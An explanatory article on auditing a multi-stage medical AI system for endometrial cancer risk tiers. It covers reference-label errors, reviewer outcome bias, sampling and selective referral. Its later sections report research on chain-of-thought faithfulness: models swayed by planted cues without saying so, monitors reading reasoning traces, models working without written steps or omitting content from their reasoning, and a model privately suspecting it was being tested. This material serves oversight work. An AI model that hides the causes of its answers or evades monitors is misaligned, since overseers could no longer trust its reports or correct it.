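A wrong reference label can make a sound run look like a coincidence, and such errors can make up a large part of what an audit finds. Suppose a detector for a yes-or-no finding is wrong in 3% of patients, the reference is wrong in 2%, and their errors are independent. The detector and the reference will disagree in about 4.9% of patients, and the detector will be right in about two-fifths of those.

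An auditor who retests the patients in whom the detector and the reference disagree also needs to retest a random sample of those in whom they agree. Retesting only the disagreements can lower the detector's error count but not raise it, because it never reveals cases where the two agree but are both wrong.

Where experts disagree, Gitau recommends recording the disagreement in the label instead of settling it by a vote. If one of three pathologists calls a tumour p53abn and two do not, a p53abn trigger can count as two-thirds of an error. The audit should also report how well the experts agreed overall. If they disagree with each other in 8% of cases, a detector that disagrees with the reference in 5% may be as good as anyone can measure.

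Leaving out doubtful cases makes the result look cleaner than it is. Dai and colleagues excluded 12 borderline cases from their trigger audit. Those 12 included both of the rule violations in their wider count, so the audit recorded none. Taib and colleagues ignored marks outside the known tumours in cancerous breasts, because some might have been undetected cancers. This avoids unfair penalties, but it also leaves false marks in those breasts out of their lesion-level score.

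### Reviewers who know how the case ended

People judge the same decision more harshly when it ends badly, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) tested this on 62 Dutch doctors who supervise trainee general practitioners. Each read six invented cases in which a trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering or testing for a plausible alternative. In one, the trainee treated breathlessness as pneumonia and did not check for a blood clot in the lung. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient recovered or the trainee turned out to have missed the real diagnosis.

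The supervisors gave the trainee an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average score for the same mistake was a pass or a fail depending on the outcome. They also made more criticisms when the patient did not recover (an average of 2.35, compared with 1.80). Yet about 97% of their comments were about the trainee's reasoning, not the result, so the outcome can affect a reviewer's score even when the written feedback is entirely about the process. Scoring the case again after writing the feedback made no significant difference.

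van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which doctors found twice as many errors in a diagnostic process when the diagnosis proved wrong. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated a well-known 1988 experiment on medical decisions and again found that outcomes influenced the ratings. These studies used written cases about human decisions, so the size of the effect in an audit of AI may differ.

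Outcome bias would hide the errors that an audit of steps is meant to find. A reviewer who knows the tier was right will tend to be lenient about a doubtful subtype. The people who label the intermediate results should therefore not see the final label, the patient's later health or the system's own finding. In Chen and colleagues' study of unsafe decisions, the raters knew the final diagnosis.

Hospitals can also miss these cases by investigating only bad outcomes. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* (2026) recommends that surgeons also review operations that went well and ask whether their decisions were right for the right reasons. For an AI system, this means drawing part of the audit sample from cases with correct final labels.

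### One wrong step or an average?

An auditor who has scored every step must decide how to combine the scores. A strict rule fails a run if any step is wrong, as the tau-bench study of customer-service agents did. This penalises long runs. If each step has a 2% chance of error, independent of the others, the share of runs without an error is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% for ten steps

0.98³⁰ ≈ 55% for thirty steps

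although the system is equally reliable at each step in both cases. Averaging avoids this and gives 98% both times. But an average treats a misspelt street name and a false p53abn finding as equally important, and one dangerous error barely lowers it.

A reasonable compromise is to fail a run for a wrong trigger, because a trigger alone can change the treatment, and to report an average for the remaining steps. The insertion test helps decide which findings to treat as triggers, since it shows which wrong findings change the label and in which patients. Chakraborty left a similar problem open for lesions of unequal importance. Any weights will reflect a clinical judgement, which the auditor should state.

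### Keeping the cost down

Making reference labels for every stage takes a lot of expert work. For the mammograms that Taib and colleagues used, experienced radiologists had outlined each tumour using biopsy reports, and another expert later rechecked all 328. The outlines could be reused, though, and served to score both the AI and more than a thousand people.

An auditor can also check more of the cases where errors are likely or harmful and fewer of the rest. Suppose a trigger fires in 150 of 1,000 patients. The auditor retests all 150 and a random 85 of the other 850, so that each of the 85 stands for ten patients. If the retests find six false triggers and two missed ones, the estimate for all 1,000 patients is six false triggers and 20 missed ones. The estimate for missed triggers is rough, because finding two in a sample of 85 is compatible with anything from about 2 to 70 among the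 850. If missed triggers are the main worry, the auditor should spend more of the budget on patients in whom the trigger didn't fire.

### Records and legal duties

An auditor can replay a decision only if the system stores what each stage passed to the next. For each decision, EndoGov keeps the matched rule and its source in the guidelines, the origin of the molecular finding, the validator's verdict, the chain of reasoning and the confidence. An auditor would also want the version of the rules and the original test results.

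Only a comparison with reference labels can show which findings in such a log were false. The number of entries does not measure error. EndoGov's validator recorded 261 interventions in 541 patients, but most were routine applications of a rule.

According to Gitau, the EU's AI Act of 2024 classes diagnostic AI as high-risk and requires documented data governance, human oversight, traceability and monitoring after deployment. Traceability lets an inspector follow a patient's high-risk tier back to a p53abn finding, but doesn't establish that the finding was true. Gitau adds that the Act does not define high-quality data for cases where experts disagree about the labels, and that published performance studies rarely describe monitoring in adequate detail.

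The CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI reporting guidelines for clinical trials of AI recommend that researchers report results by subgroup and describe how the system fails. As Gitau describes them, neither the Act nor these guidelines explicitly call for the error rate of each intermediate stage. A hospital that wants those rates should ask the manufacturer for them.

### Acting on the results

The pattern of errors suggests what to repair. If many labels are wrong despite correct findings, the rules need work, whereas repeated confusion of two subtypes means the system needs a better detector. For EndoGov, Dai and colleagues propose training a separate classifier to distinguish p53abn from NSMP tumours. A hospital can also leave the system unchanged and use it to decide only the cases in which its findings are most reliable.

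Dai and colleagues simulated this in their main cohort by letting EndoGov decide only when it had direct DNA evidence and referring everyone else to a doctor. EndoGov decided 66.9% of cases and made five errors, an accuracy of 98.6%. The other 26 of its 31 wrong tiers were in the referred third, so doctors would have reviewed about seven patients for each error they had a chance to correct. The simulation did not include the doctors' decisions, so it does not show how many of the 26 they would have corrected.

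Choosing cases by the source of the evidence worked better than using the system's stated probabilities, which were too confident to be useful. For the external cohort, however, Dai and colleagues used a different policy and released only cases with 100% confidence in which a high-priority rule had fixed the tier. The system handled 17 of the 95 patients (17.9%) and assigned all of them the correct tier. The other 78 went to a doctor, including all 15 errors and 63 correct cases. With only 17 cases released, the result is still compatible with an error rate of up to 16%. It also isn't an independent test of the main cohort's policy, because the policy had changed.

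Both simulations measured success only by final labels. If the 12 false triggers arose from direct DNA evidence, the policy for the main cohort would have released them all, and about 3.3% of the released patients would have had a false subtype on file, more than twice the 1.4% with a wrong tier. Because a wrong subtype can affect care even when the tier is right, a hospital that adopts such a policy should measure the accuracy of both subtype and tier among the patients it no longer refers.

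## Can an audit trust a model's own account of its reasoning?

EndoGov's rules read the subtype from the molecular agent's form, so an auditor who finds "p53abn" there knows which value the system used. But when GPT-4o helped settle a soft-path patient's tier, the stored reasoning is text the model wrote. It may describe how the model reached the tier, but nothing in the system guarantees that it does.

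A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it. The steps it writes can therefore influence its answer, but so can anything else in its input, whether or not the steps mention it. Researchers call an account *faithful* if it reports what led to the answer.

Suppose a language model assigns risk tiers, and a referral letter wrongly describes a stage III patient's NSMP tumour as p53abn. The model answers "high" and explains that stage III disease is high-risk. Both the explanation and the tier are correct. But if the error in the letter determined the model's answer, the model could give the same tier to a stage IA patient whose letter contains the same error. An auditor who checked only the written explanation and the tier would mark both correct and miss the false trigger that had decided the case.

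Conversely, a written step can be wrong without affecting the model's decision. In the customer-service study, the written reasoning gave the wrong departure time, but this had no effect on the choice of flight.

An audit doesn't need a complete account of a model's reasoning. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that multiplies long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The text omits a step that the model used, but any reader can fill it in. They care more about *monitorability*, which here means whether a reader can predict some property of the model's behaviour from its reasoning. For an auditor of triggers, that property is which finding determined the label.

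### Planting a cue

The usual test of faithfulness is to plant a cue in the input, such as a sentence recommending one answer, and run the model with and without it. If the cue changes the answer and the model's account of its reasoning doesn't mention it, the account has left out a cause of the answer.

As in a replay test, each version needs repeated runs. Suppose an auditor runs a case 30 times without the mistaken letter and 30 times with it, and the model answers "high" in 6 runs and 18 runs respectively. If p₀ and p₁ are those two rates, then

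effect of the cue = p₁ − p₀ = 60% − 20% = 40 points

share of cued "high" answers due to the cue = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 2/3

About 12 of the 18 answers are therefore due to the letter. If all 18 explanations cite only the cancer's stage, about 12 of them leave out the real cause, and the auditor can't tell which ones.

Even if a cue has no effect, the rate will by chance be higher with the cue for up to half of the questions. An auditor who keeps all of those questions will wrongly conclude that the model concealed the cue's influence. Guan and colleagues avoid this by using 60% of the runs to pick the questions on which the cue clearly had an effect, and the rest to measure whether the reasoning reveals that effect. In one of their evaluations, chance differences had produced an apparent fall in monitorability during training.

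Pungitore and colleagues included a hint in their intensive-care task by giving a wrong category as their own guess, and asked the models to say if they used it. Accuracy was generally lowest when the prompt contained a hint, which is evidence that the hint influenced the models' answers, whether or not they reported using it.

### Misleading context in medical questions

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compares two kinds of cue on the same 8,627 multiple-choice questions. Each cue is a single sentence added after the answer options. One gives invented clinical evidence for a particular wrong option, and the other only asserts that this option is correct. Matching versions support the right option, and a control version has no added sentence.

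The tests covered R1-14B (a small open model), OSS-120B (a larger open model), and GPT-5.4 (a frontier model that shows users only its response). The last two columns below come from a subset of 1,153 questions.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response mentioned the evidence | Response mentioned the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 90% | 27% |
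| OSS-120B | 43% | 62% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 48% | 13% |

The bare assertion influenced all three models more than the invented evidence did. Their responses mentioned it less, possibly because it contained no clinical claim that they could discuss or cite as an argument.

What an auditor can infer from a response that doesn't mention the cue therefore depends on the type of cue. GPT-5.4 chose the suggested option in 61% of the responses that didn't mention the assertion, but in only 2% of those that didn't mention the false evidence. Across all its responses in the subset, it chose the wrong option without mentioning the cue in about 53% of cases with an assertion and 1% of cases with evidence.

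An assertion attributed to an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong option 71 percentage points more often, while the same assertion attributed to a patient raised the rate by only 4 points.

A false trigger that a detector passes to a language model is more like an assertion than evidence, because it often arrives as a bare finding from a source the model has little reason to doubt. The comparison with Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment is loose, since they planted final answers rather than intermediate findings, always put them in the same place, and used exam questions rather than patient records.

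### Reading the trace instead of the response

The two open models also reveal their *reasoning trace*, the text they write before the response. Their traces mentioned the cue 81% to 98% of the time. To test how much this helps an overseer, Linzmayer and Elhadad had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, read either the trace or the response and estimate whether something other than the clinical evidence had steered the decision. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the answers given without a cue.

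With OSS-120B's traces, it caught 46% of the decisions that had followed a false cue, and 78% when its instructions described typical signs of steering, such as an answer that appears late without support from the earlier steps. With responses alone, it never caught more than 32%. The researchers identified the signs from the same data, so it would probably catch less than 78% in new cases.

Even the best result would leave an auditor with many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 decisions had been steered, a monitor with these rates would catch 39 of them from the traces and wrongly flag about 48 of the other 950. From the responses, it would catch 16 and also wrongly flag about 48.

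Some traces never mention the cue but are still influenced by it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from R1-14B, all ending in the planted answer. They cut each one off at various points, pasted the first part after the same question without the cue, and let the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the planted answer had to come from the pasted text. When the original cue was false evidence, the model typically chose the planted answer half the time once it had about a third of the trace, but when the cue was a bare assertion, it needed nearly three-quarters. The later rise may partly reflect ordinary reasoning, in which a model also tends to settle on an answer near the end.

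The results fit an earlier account in which a hidden cue biases many small judgements instead of producing one obvious mistake. An auditor who scores each step separately could then pass every step and miss the cue's influence.

### Errors that disappear without comment

Pungitore and colleagues use the term *restoration error* for a mistake in a model's written reasoning that the model later corrects without acknowledging it. For example, a model might wrongly write that a patient had a tube in the windpipe, refer to a mask two steps later, and correctly classify the patient as having had a mask.

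Such a run should not count as a false trigger that happened to produce the right label. In EndoGov, the false subtype was still on the form when the rules were applied. In this run, the error seems to have disappeared before the model reached its answer. We can't tell from the text whether the model noticed the mistake or had the right value all along and wrote the wrong word.

An auditor can test whether a mistake in the model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the text off just after the mistake and letting the model continue many times. If the model nearly always reaches the correct label, the mistake has little influence on the answer. If it often reaches a wrong label, the original correct answer was partly luck.

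All three models that Pungitore and colleagues tested made restoration errors, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 made the most. It was also the only one designed to write out a detailed thought process before answering, so it may simply have had more chances to make them. The two reviewers agreed poorly about which responses contained errors, so any count is rough.

### Solving problems without written steps

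An audit of written steps also assumes that the model needs to write them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models before release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

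凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that, without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

A specialist probably needs less time than that to assign a risk tier from a known subtype and stage. Mathematics is only a rough guide to medicine, but a current frontier model may well choose the tier without using the steps it writes. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out steps, those steps are more likely to be part of how it reached the answer.

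Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The AISI tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models whose initial training made them better at predicting text could solve more problems without written reasoning. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

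draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks all frontier developers to publish how their models' ability to work without written reasoning changes with the quality of that initial training. An auditor could use such figures to judge whether a task is hard enough for the written steps to matter.

Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it made other models' reasoning more relevant to their final answers. A hospital therefore can't assume that a result for one model holds for another, or even for the next version of the same model.

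### Translating internal activity into text

Information missing from a model's text may still be present in its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that uses two copies of the model to translate activations into text. The first copy writes an explanation of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

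In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although it never wrote this. Such suspicion could also affect cue tests, because a model that recognises a planted finding as artificial may not treat it like a real one.

A natural language autoencoder's explanations of a model's activations can be wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training explicitly rewards only reconstruction of the activations, not faithfulness. The tool sometimes invents details that aren't in the text the model was reading. An auditor can catch these by reading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to check. Anthropic looks for themes across explanations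 instead of relying on single claims, and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes too much compute to run on every word of a long record.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's concern about unwritten reasoning had made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

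### Evidence for each kind of system

In a pipeline of separate components, the auditor can rely on the log to show which value each stage passed on, and on replay tests to show how that value affected the final label. The auditor still needs a reference label to check whether the value was true.

A language model's reasoning trace, if readable, is a good place to look for suspect cases. If the trace includes a false finding, the auditor should remove that finding from the input and run the case again several times. If the trace includes nothing suspicious, the case should stay in the pool for random checks.

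An auditor who can read only the model's response should give its explanation little weight and rely on the insertion test instead. Activations could provide more leads, but usually only the developer can access them.

Developers can make a language model easier to audit by splitting its task. One call to the model could read the records and enter the subtype and stage on a form, and ordinary code could then assign the tier from the form alone. The form would then contain the values the system actually used to assign the tier, as in EndoGov's hard path. If a single call writes both the form and the tier, the form is only the model's own account of its reasoning, and the model may have chosen the tier for some other reason.
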